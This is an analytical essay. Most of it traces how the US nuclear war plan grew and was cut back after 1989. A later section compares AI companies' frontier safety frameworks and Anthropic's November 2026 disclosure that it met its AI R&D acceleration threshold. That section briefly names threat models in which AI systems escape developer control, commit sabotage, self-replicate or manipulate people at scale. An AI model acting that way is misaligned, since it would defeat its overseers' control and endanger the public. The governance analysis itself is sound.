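A president's part in writing a war plan is to sign a short directive. The defense secretary's staff turns it into a list of objectives, the Joint Chiefs' staff turns that into assignments for the commands, and the planners choose targets and weapons. Kristensen and Norris quote Admiral James Ellis, who headed SAC's successor after the Cold War, as saying that the president's direction to him was less than two pages long and that the Joint Staff's explanation of "what the president really meant to say" was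 26 pages.

A longer document is not necessarily a distortion, because two pages cannot tell an officer what to do about a particular airfield. The trouble is that each group has to decide what the previous one meant, and the president rarely sees the result. Admiral Miller, a deputy director of the planning staff under Nixon, said that "the true strategy evolves" in the implementation, whatever officials decide in policy meetings. (Kristensen and Norris call him James, but he seems to be Gerry Miller, one of the staff's original members in 1960.)

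In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Gerry Miller, 1986* (1986), Miller described the staff's first weeks. He had brought the written guidance from Washington and admired it, but it did not include instructions for producing a plan. The staff set up a policy committee of representatives from the services and commands to interpret the guidance. The committee also approved the reliability estimates for each weapon, and by choosing low estimates it could enlarge the attack without departing from anything a president had signed.

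Miller remembered the 1960 guidance as very clear that destroying urban industry came before attacking military forces. Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, studied the plan that year and thought it essentially targeted military forces. Historians who have read the declassified record agree that military forces had priority. Miller may have misremembered after 26 years. Otherwise, he understood the guidance's main priority quite differently from Kistiakowsky, even though he was one of the people responsible for interpreting it.

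Nobody outside Omaha could notice such differences. The plan had its own level of classification, and few people in the White House or Congress ever saw it. Burr writes that no one, military or civilian, was responsible for deciding how many weapons the plan should contain, so the number depended on what the services had bought with their budgets.

The White House made this secrecy worse. Carter sent copies of his 1980 directive only to the vice president and the defense secretary, and Secretary of State Edmund Muskie learned of it from the newspapers. Brzezinski argued that targeting was too sensitive for "diplomatists". SAC's officers had withheld information from Kissinger in much the same way.

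In a memo published in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States 1977–1980 Volume IV National Security Policy*, White House staff told Carter that nuclear planning would reflect his preferences only if there was "repeated interaction" between him and the planning process, and urged him to accept invitations to Omaha. But presidents had little time for this, and the work was slow. In 1973 the director of the Joint Staff estimated that adding new options would take up to two years. Planners could also expect to deal with a different president before long. Nixon signed his directive seven months before he resigned, and Carter's defense secretary approved the detailed instructions for the 1980 directive less than two weeks before Carter lost the election.

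One change under President Johnson went much more smoothly. Since the 1950s, senior commanders had held secret instructions for responding if a nuclear attack killed the president or cut him off. Under the version in force in 1968, they were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one had attacked, and even if the attack was accidental or non-nuclear. On October 14, Johnson's advisers recommended a limited response against the responsible country, and a non-nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. "This was dangerous," his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, said of the old version. The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the change the next day.

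In this case the president was changing instructions that he approved himself, and he could read the new version before signing it. He did not need a planning staff to redesign thousands of flights. The comparison suggests that presidents could change nuclear policy quickly when they controlled the text. The forces may still have been unable to carry out the limited response, since the SIOP included no small attacks.

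### Did presidents want the plan as it was?

Another possible explanation is that the presidents got roughly what they wanted. A leader can be horrified by a threat and still think it prevents war, and his horror may even convince him that it works. Eisenhower thought the destruction projected in 1958 was about right. In 1961 McNamara rejected "minimum deterrence", a small force of submarine missiles aimed at cities, because he thought it would not protect American allies. Nixon's 1974 directive kept the plans for large attacks in case a limited war got out of control.

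At a meeting in April 1979, Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance agreed that the threat to the Soviet population was what really deterred its leaders. Defense Secretary Harold Brown disagreed. The targeting review that Carter had ordered, published by the National Security Archive, conceded that "we are not sure what deters the Soviets". Because officials did not know which part of the threat was working, they had a reason to leave all of it in place.

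No president abolished the massive attack. Most of them objected to having no alternative to it, so they asked for more options, which planners could add without removing any weapons. Much of the apparent failure to reduce the plan therefore came from presidents not asking for a reduction.

But deterrence does not explain why the additional options were missing or false, since Soviet leaders could not see these details. A false option would have done great harm in a war, because Reagan's directive relied on surviving cities to give Soviet leaders a reason to stop. Carter and Reagan had asked for the additional options and had no reason to want false ones. The secrecy and the rewriting of guidance explain the missing and false options much better.

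Rosenberg's claim that a firm limit from above would have made the plan smaller was not tested in these years. Presidents asked for more choices, better control and less damage to cities, but none of the directives described here set a maximum number of weapons or deaths.

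## What finally cut the plans back?

In November 1989, the month the Berlin Wall opened, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and General Colin Powell, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ordered a review of how the military chose its nuclear targets. The review ended in May 1991, according to *Nuclear Weapons Targeting Process* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. It led to the first deep cuts in the SIOP. Planners had reduced the number of targets only twice before, and both times they soon added new ones because new weapons had arrived.

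A small team of Pentagon civilians under Frank Miller did most of the work. They had been studying the plan since the mid-1980s, when they found that options meant to spare cities would have destroyed them. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells their story in *The Bomb* (2020), which Energy Skeptic's *The Nuclear Bomb is Back!* excerpts at length. (He is not Edward Kaplan, the historian who wrote *To Kill Nations*.)

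### Target by target

In the 1980s, Miller found that the option to spare cities exempted only 24 "urban areas". Planners defined an urban area as a circle in which 95 percent of a city's people lived, so they could still attack factories and headquarters outside the circle. The smallest "limited" attack used nearly 1,000 missiles, although Soviet radar could distinguish only about 200 before they blurred together. The missile, submarine and bomber commanders had each demanded a part in every option, and because bombers are slow, even a limited attack would have lasted hours.

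Miller's team still needed the rules behind these choices. A lieutenant colonel on loan from the JSTPS, whom some suspected of being there partly to watch Miller, gave him a copy of the Blue Book, a thick manual of the formulas planners used to match weapons to targets. With the manual and Cheney's order, the team could go through the plan and check whether the guidance required each target, and how many weapons it took to destroy it.

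| Target | What the plan assigned | What the reviewers learned |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber base at Tiksi, in the Arctic | 17 weapons | It was a backup base, too cold and windy to use for more than half the year |
| Soviet transport network | 725 weapons | Planners had picked rail yards by capacity and rail bridges by length, whether or not the army used them, and had left out road bridges |
| Soviet tanks | Weapons for the tanks, the tank factory, its steel mill, the ore plant and the mine | Planners thought the Soviet Union could rebuild the factory if any link survived |
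| Missile defense site near Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport | 69 weapons | The guidance demanded near-certain destruction, and intelligence officers rated the interceptors highly |
| Everything within 50 miles of Moscow | 689 weapons | Few officers, even at the JSTPS, had known the total |

In 1962 planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the targeting staff disclosed the new figure only after Miller demanded it, and it astonished Cheney.

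The formula for damage expectancy helps explain how planners could assign 69 weapons to a single site. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each warhead has a 5 percent chance of getting past the interceptors and doing the required damage. The chance that all of them fail is then 0.95 raised to the power of the number of warheads. A planner whose goal was a 97 percent chance of success would need 69 warheads to bring the chance of failure below 3 percent. The reviewers did not change this number, because it followed from guidance they had no authority to ignore. When Western inspectors saw the site after the Cold War, they found that it could not have shot down a single warhead.

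Gil Klinger, who worked for Miller, asked the planners how many weapons they needed. An officer told him that the staff was not allowed to work that out. It took the weapons the commands gave it and aimed them at the targets on the list. The rule dated from 1960, when the Navy feared that SAC would use the war plan to control everyone's budget. It kept SAC's planners out of decisions about forces, but it also meant that the people who knew the plan best never asked whether a smaller force would do. *History of the United States Strategic Command* (Clark, Giroux and White, 2004), the official history of SAC's successor, also concludes that separating targeting from force decisions contributed to "essentially unchallenged growth in the target base".

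Klinger's discovery is good evidence that the process Rosenberg saw behind SIOP-62, in which the plan grew with the stockpile, was still going on thirty years later. The plan could also create demand for weapons indirectly. GAO notes that if projected damage fell too low, the military would probably ask for more or better weapons. Intelligence analysts had several times changed their estimates of how strong some Soviet targets were, and only one of those changes was a response to something the Soviet Union had built.

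### How large was the cut?

In April 1991 the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* that the Pentagon was deleting more than 1,000 of about 8,500 targets, and perhaps more than 2,000. About 1,000 of them were in Eastern Europe, including steel mills in Bulgaria and tank factories in Czechoslovakia. Inside the Soviet Union, the reviewers removed doubtful targets such as reserve airstrips and unstaffed backup command posts. They also revised rules that assigned four or more weapons to an underground command center and set damage expectancy too high.

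Later accounts give much bigger numbers. Fred Kaplan writes that the team cut the required number of strategic weapons from about 12,000 to 5,888, and eventually to 3,500. General Lee Butler took command of SAC in January 1991. In a 1999 speech, *General Lee Butler Addresses the Canadian Network Against Nuclear Weapons*, he recalled that he had found 12,500 targets in the plan and cut them by 75 percent, which would leave about 3,100.

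These accounts cover different periods. The Soviet Union still existed when the newspaper article appeared. It collapsed that December, and Cheney had a very small group of officials re-examine the plans, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Butler's figure includes everything up to his retirement in early 1994. In *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, he says going through all the targets took him three years, nearly his whole time in command.

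They also measure different things. If planners put two weapons on a bunker instead of four, the number of weapons falls by half and the number of targets stays the same. This can't explain the whole gap, though. The newspaper's figures imply about 1.4 weapons per target before the review. Removing 2,000 targets and keeping 5,888 weapons would have left only 0.9 per target. That ratio is possible, because one explosion can destroy several neighboring installations, but it would have been a drastic change. More likely, the newspaper's sources described deletions already made or approved, while 5,888 was the number of weapons the team thought the plan needed.

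The starting totals don't agree either. Butler counted 12,500 targets and about 10,000 weapons, whereas the newspaper reported fewer targets than weapons. He may have counted individual installations where others counted aiming points, and he was speaking from memory. But by unofficial estimates, the plan had 2,500 to 3,000 targets around the year 2000, so a final reduction of roughly three quarters is believable.

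### Soldiers or civilians?

According to the 1991 article, military leaders, not civilians, asked for the review. A former senior officer told the Los Angeles Times that the strategic forces had "taken on a life of their own". *Reining in Nuclear War Planners* (Tannenwald 2020), a review of Fred Kaplan's book, instead credits "Frank Miller and a group of civilians". Butler says he cut the targets himself.

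Much of this disagreement arises because the accounts describe different steps. Cheney, a civilian, and Powell, a soldier, ordered the review together. The newspaper that credited military leaders with asking for it also reported that senior Pentagon civilians carried it out. Butler had pushed for reform as head of plans on the Joint Staff before he moved to SAC, where he could put it into effect.

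Some senior officers wanted cuts early. Butler recalls a 1989 briefing at which Energy Department officials presented plans to double their capacity for making warheads, for billions of dollars. He says he told them that the military would be cutting its requirements by half. If he has the date right, Powell's staff was considering a 50 percent cut around the time the review began, well before Miller's team could have calculated one.

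Below that level, officers resisted. In a chapter he wrote for Butler's memoir, Miller said military authorities had for decades "thwarted every effort" by civilians to understand the plan, the Center for Public Integrity reports. Colonels and generals on the Joint Staff also fought Miller's inquiries, then were stunned to learn how much SAC had kept from them.

Butler doubted that anyone before him had examined every target, because the staff divided the plan into sections and gave each to a different group. But by Kaplan's account, Miller's team had already been doing this for months when Butler arrived. The civilians probably deserve credit for the analysis, and Cheney, Powell and Butler for making it impossible for the planners to refuse. The evidence comes mostly from the people involved, and Butler and Miller are close friends. The Joint Staff also removed some details of the dispute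 from the memoir before publication.

### Why it happened then

The collapse of the Warsaw Pact explains the Eastern European cuts, because Soviet troops were leaving and the six countries were no longer enemies. It explains the cuts inside the Soviet Union less well. In 1991 Pentagon officials still saw Soviet missile modernization continuing "unabated", and the base at Tiksi was no colder than it had been in 1980.

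Budget cuts and treaties reduced the number of weapons. The Pentagon expected its spending to fall by a quarter by 1995, and planned to buy 75 B-2 bombers instead of 132. On July 31, 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, which limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads. Because the JSTPS assigned targets to whatever weapons were available, such limits would have made the plan smaller even without civilian review.

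The review went well below what START required, although its figure of 5,888 is close to the treaty's limit of 6,000. START counted bombs on aircraft leniently, and the Los Angeles Times expected about 9,000 American weapons to remain under it, so the reviewers probably did not work backward from the treaty. The later figure of 3,500, however, is exactly the ceiling in START II, which Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed in January 1993. Clark and colleagues describe how military planners spent the second half of 1992 designing a force to fit that agreement.

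This was the closest thing to a test of Rosenberg's claim that a firm limit from above would shrink the plan. The plan did shrink when the limit came, but the test isn't clean because the enemy was disappearing at the same time.

Treaties alone would not have corrected the plan's errors. With half as many weapons, a president could still have destroyed cities he meant to spare. Burr writes that in the late 1980s, before START or the Soviet collapse, officials first got planners to produce options that could reduce deaths. Civilian access seems to have mattered separately from the end of the Cold War, at least for the kinds of attack a president could order.

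Access depended on a defense secretary who would insist on it. Earlier secretaries had signed guidance and left the planners to apply it. Cheney gave Miller authority and took the time to understand the results. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, supported him, but the White House otherwise had little involvement in the review.

Butler had been an Air Force officer for about thirty years, including as a bomber pilot, but says he first got full access to the plan on his first day at SAC. He called it "the single most absurd and irresponsible document" he had ever reviewed. He withdrew his support for $40 billion of new nuclear weapons programs, all of which the government then cancelled, and recommended abolishing SAC. SAC and the JSTPS both closed on June 1, 1992, which angered staff in Omaha, and a new Strategic Command took over the planning.

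Butler's reaction depended on timing as well as on seeing the whole plan. He saw it just as its purpose was disappearing, and he calls that timing "the saving grace". The twelve commanders before him could have asked to see everything too. His immediate predecessor, General Jack Chain, told Congress in 1990 that he needed 10,000 weapons because SAC had identified 10,000 targets.

Officials could cut the plan without coming to see nuclear weapons as immoral. Butler did come to see them that way and campaigned for their abolition after he retired, but Miller still believes in deterrence and supports a substantial arsenal. He objected to the plan because the planners had not followed their instructions and had used far more weapons than those instructions required.

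### Did protest reach the war plan?

Opponents of nuclear weapons had their clearest success with testing. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and over the next few years scientists organized petitions against testing. Parents in St. Louis sent researchers their children's baby teeth to be measured for radioactive strontium. In November 1961, tens of thousands of American women joined a one-day protest called Women Strike for Peace. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in August 1963 to stop testing in the air, in space and under water. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave the protesters much of the credit, although the Cuban missile crisis had also given Washington and Moscow a reason to agree.

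The treaty kept fallout out of the air, but it allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty did not change the SIOP, and the American stockpile kept growing until 1967.

In the early 1980s the Freeze movement called on both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution the following May. President Reagan opposed a freeze, but in April 1982, as the movement grew, he said in a radio address that nobody could win a nuclear war and told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them.

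In November 1983 around 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Reagan had seen it a month earlier and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He also concluded from it that the country needed a deterrent. Around that time he learned from intelligence reports that Soviet leaders might fear an American first strike. His adviser Robert McFarlane remembered him reacting with "genuine anxiety". In 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to eliminate a class of missiles. Protest and the film may well have influenced Reagan, but so did his own dislike of nuclear weapons, the intelligence reports and, above all, Gorbachev.

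None of this shrank the war plan during the 1980s. The largest attack option in 1971 would have used 4,200 weapons, and by 1991 the plan had about 12,000 available. Reagan's 1981 directive on targeting remained in force until 1997, according to Kristensen and Norris.

The best evidence that outside pressure influenced the plan is one sentence in the 1991 article, which says that "Congressional, academic and press criticism" had helped create pressure for the review. The sentence describes specialists asking how SAC chose its targets, and doesn't mention marches or films. Even critics in Congress had little information. Senator John McCain and Representative John Kasich asked for the GAO study, but the auditors could not see the policy documents or the details of the plan, so they relied on what officials told them.

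Officials told the auditors that they had removed overlaps with NATO's nuclear plan several years earlier. But Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *On Serendipity, Enlightened Leadership and Persistence* quotes Butler as writing that when he became head of plans, he found that allied pilots would have risked their lives to bomb "targets already destroyed by U.S. strategic missiles". Miller says that this problem was eventually fixed. The auditors could not check which account was right.

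The theory of nuclear winter had no visible effect on the plan. Miller looked into effects other than blast during the review, but told the Center for Public Integrity that there was never enough reliable data to measure them. He therefore kept the "blast only" rules, which did not account for smoke.

Protesters could still plausibly have influenced the plan indirectly by making arms treaties more popular, since later treaties did limit the number of weapons that planners had to assign. But the United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to negotiate START and signed it well after the Freeze movement had faded, so it is hard to say how much the movement contributed.

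### What lasted

The number of weapons never returned to its Cold War level. In September 1991 and January 1992, Bush also made large cuts without waiting for a treaty, taking bombers off alert and removing nuclear weapons from surface ships. The Nautilus Institute's *STRATCOM's View* (2001) describes the American nuclear posture that year as "in turmoil".

The leaders of the new Strategic Command soon became cautious, and by the summer of 1993 they thought it would be premature and imprudent to negotiate further reductions until Russia had solved its internal problems and carried out existing agreements. START II never took effect. Butler complained in 1999 that American policy was still essentially Reagan's. That understated what he had achieved, since he had cut most of the targets, but the missiles were still ready to launch within minutes.

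President Clinton replaced Reagan's directive in 1997. He reduced planning for strikes on Russia but increased it for China and for smaller states with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The military interpreted the new directive as still requiring a stockpile of 10,000 warheads. In 2002 President George W. Bush lowered the requirement for Russia again, which allowed the stockpile to be cut by nearly half, but the plan grew to cover more countries. The Federation of American Scientists' *White House Guidance Led to New Nuclear Strike Plans Against Proliferators* reports that strikes on regional states became part of the national war plan, whereas in the 1990s no such plans had been ready for immediate use. By 2011 the plan covered six adversaries, and Kristensen and Norris estimated that about 800 warheads were on high alert.

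President Obama's experience suggests that civilian access alone is not enough. *Principals with Agency* (2022) examines three nuclear policy reviews from his eight years in office. His officials heard competing arguments from inside and outside the government, and Obama was firmly committed to reducing the role of nuclear weapons, but the military got the outcome it favored. The study argues that civilians often defer to officers because opposing them is politically damaging, even when they have the information to disagree. Tannenwald notes that civilians resisted too, including Obama's defense secretary, Ashton Carter, who opposed limiting nuclear weapons to deterring nuclear attack. Cheney had far more favorable conditions, because his senior officers wanted cuts and the main enemy was collapsing.

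In 2013 Obama changed the guidance to require planners to apply the law of war. This included the rules that attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets and that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The first rule adds little, since planners already said they did not target civilians. The second could matter much more, because judging whether civilian deaths are excessive requires estimating how many there would be. Burr writes that the change may have led to new estimates of deaths under more restrictive options, but this is unclear because what planners do remains highly secret.

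More recent guidance has moved toward deterring several enemies at once. In 2024, President Biden directed planners to prepare to deter Russia, China and North Korea simultaneously. His administration said the United States did not need as many weapons as all its rivals combined, but might have to change the size or makeup of its forces.

New START, which had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on February 5, 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty. Independent analysts estimated in 2025 that the American military stockpile contained about 3,700 warheads, of which roughly 1,770 were deployed. Most of the rest were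 in reserve, and the United States could load many of them onto its existing missiles and bombers.

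## What do AI companies' frameworks say about catastrophe?

The guidance for the first SIOP, the US plan for nuclear war, specified a 90 percent chance of severe damage to certain targets but no limit on deaths. AI companies write frontier safety frameworks to prevent deaths, but these don't include a limit either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe harms they want to avoid and the model capabilities that might lead to them, but none of their frameworks gives a probability of catastrophe the company would accept.

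The frameworks also set very different thresholds for catastrophe. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property, and if the model contributed in a specified way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses similar figures to define "systemic risk", according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI published the framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets the Californian law and a European code of practice. The threshold is much higher in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an older document that the company calls the foundation of its approach. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries,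 or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves "catastrophic risk" for the worst harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems." Anthropic addresses California's legal definition in separate documents. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to "severe harm" without giving a numerical threshold. An accident that killed 60 people could therefore count as a catastrophe under California law but fall well short of one under the companies' own policies.

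### The thresholds and who applies them

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on July 8, 2026 has four capability thresholds. In the table, "misaligned" describes an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| Threshold | What AI systems could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use one | Keep protections at least as strong as today's, including programs that screen for dangerous requests |
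| New chemical and biological weapons | Stand in for one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would need, for a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting such threats |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the systems' abilities and behavior, and on how staff monitor them |
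| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or double the pace of AI progress | Log and analyze all critical development work, fund ambitious security projects and test its models' alignment |

Alongside its own plans, Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." For example, it recommends that at the threshold for automated research, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even its chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

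Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development can continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects board members. The board and the trust have to approve a decision only when it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. An internal group advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decisions. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in September 2025 it added one for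 models that could manipulate people on a large scale. All three companies decide for themselves whether the models they plan to sell are safe enough.

### How Anthropic's commitments changed

Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, to pause development if a model was about to reach the next level of danger and adequate safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company kept this commitment in the policy for more than two years while changing much of the rest.

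| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Reaching the threshold for a model that can copy itself and survive on its own now led to more testing instead of stronger safeguards | Models at that level would not need the safeguards |
| October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of every three | The shorter interval left too little time to improve the tests |
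| May 2025 | The stronger security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the likeliest route to harm |
| February 2026 | Separate company plans and industry recommendations replaced the promise to keep its own risk acceptable whatever rivals did | A developer that paused alone could leave the field to less careful ones |
| April 2026 | "Double the rate of progress" meant progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
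| July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress would not meet the research threshold, even if it would be far slower without AI | The threshold is for the start of dramatic self-improvement |

Anthropic made some of these changes just as they began to matter. It decided that its stronger security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, and first applied the standard eight days later. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model did not cross the research threshold then in force, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult." Two weeks later the company replaced the entire policy.

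The 2024 revision also came after Anthropic had missed some of its own requirements. The company disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area, it had not designed its tests with the required safety margin, which was meant to give warning before a model with six times the effective computing power reached a threshold. The new policy allowed more time between evaluations and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe.

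Anthropic may have made some of these changes to avoid reaching the threshold as its models got close to it. But people also tend to discover that a definition is vague only when they have to apply it to a real case, and in 2023 nobody had to decide whether AI had doubled the pace of AI research. Anthropic also publishes a list of its changes, and in February it released a report on the risk of sabotage by a model that it thought was still below the threshold.

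The February 2026 change is much harder to describe as a clarification. Anthropic explains it as a response to a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately all do worse than they would by acting together. The company argues that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) presents the new version as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent.

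Whether the argument holds depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. If they are a few months behind and would carry on regardless, stopping would achieve little. If they are racing partly because Anthropic is, a pause might slow them down too. Every leading developer can reason the same way about the others, and if they all do, nobody stops, including those who would prefer to. When Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise, it conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

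In exchange, Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, stating whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers. It also has to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if other companies' models pose the same one. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review. The July revision slightly reduced openness within the company. Anthropic must now show the full report to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could see it.

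### When a rival goes first

In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk."

Part of that contrast comes from a change in what the words measure. OpenAI's first framework (2023) applied the "medium" limit to the risk that remained after safeguards. The 2025 categories describe what a model can do before safeguards. A model rated "High" under the new system could therefore have been releasable under the old one, provided its safeguards worked. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it changed the emphasis because safety would depend more and more on real-world safeguards as models improved.

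The competitor clause loosened OpenAI's framework. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions stop OpenAI from copying the least careful company in the field, but safeguards slightly stronger than a very careless competitor's can still be weak.

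Google DeepMind has also written that its adoption of its own measures may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's competitor clauses, by contrast, describe when it would have to do more. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match a model that crosses the research threshold, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that *all* its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will do the same, delaying if necessary. One close competitor would release Anthropic from the first duty, and one competitor without such an argument would release it from the second. The company admits that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in. It says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances, but doesn't commit to one.

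### Anthropic meets a threshold

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The disclosure appeared in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. There are two ways to meet this threshold. Models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal pace, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and a further speed-up likely to follow.

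Doubling the pace of AI progress squares the yearly gain, because each year's gain multiplies the last. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together increase effective computing power ninefold. At double the pace, two years of progress happen in one, so the increase is 9 × 9, or 81 times.

Anthropic had come very close to this threshold in its August Risk Report, which covered models as of July 15. In the public version, it said AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The research organization METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible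 we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's own example, that would mean a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the "early warning threshold". Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the models had not. Anthropic's public report was therefore probably right that the models had not crossed the threshold. But it should have disclosed how unsure the company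 was, because a small error would have changed the answer.

The same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, hiring and test results, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

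The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

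METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. This share matters because Anthropic's threshold compares the current pace with what the company would expect without much help from AI. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, then other factors alone would have raised it to 1.2. The current pace is then about 1.7 times the pace without AI, short of the doubling needed to cross the threshold. If the true speed-up is threefold, the same calculation gives 2.1, which is above the threshold. This is a strict reading of the policy, and people who know it well read it differently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), a METR researcher who had no part in the study concluded from its published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

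Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company withheld the information because it "could accelerate other AI developers." If it would, publishing it could increase the danger. Publishing it would also hurt Anthropic commercially, so the company would have a motive to withhold it even without that danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting to get the study. He endorsed another writer's proposal that Congress subpoena the redacted material.

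Anthropic's account of the risk changed quickly that autumn. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed in current models. The last two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company's research is heading.

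One good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores reflect the pace of research when researchers built the models, so a company that waits for the scores will always react late. Anthropic had also tightened this definition in July, and a company trying to avoid its own threshold could have found reasons to wait. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when it would come. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website, so a reader who followed its safety pages but not its securities filings could have missed the news.

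Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Under its policy it will log and analyze critical development work to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, pursue its security projects, examine its models for dangerous tendencies and get better at finding ways around its own safeguards. It will also publish reports on all this, with at least one outside reviewer. Meeting the threshold could lead to a delay only through the competitor clauses, which apply only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its rivals are demonstrably safe. Under the promise it dropped in February, a delay would have depended on whether its safeguards were adequate, whatever anyone else was doing.

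### Safety cases

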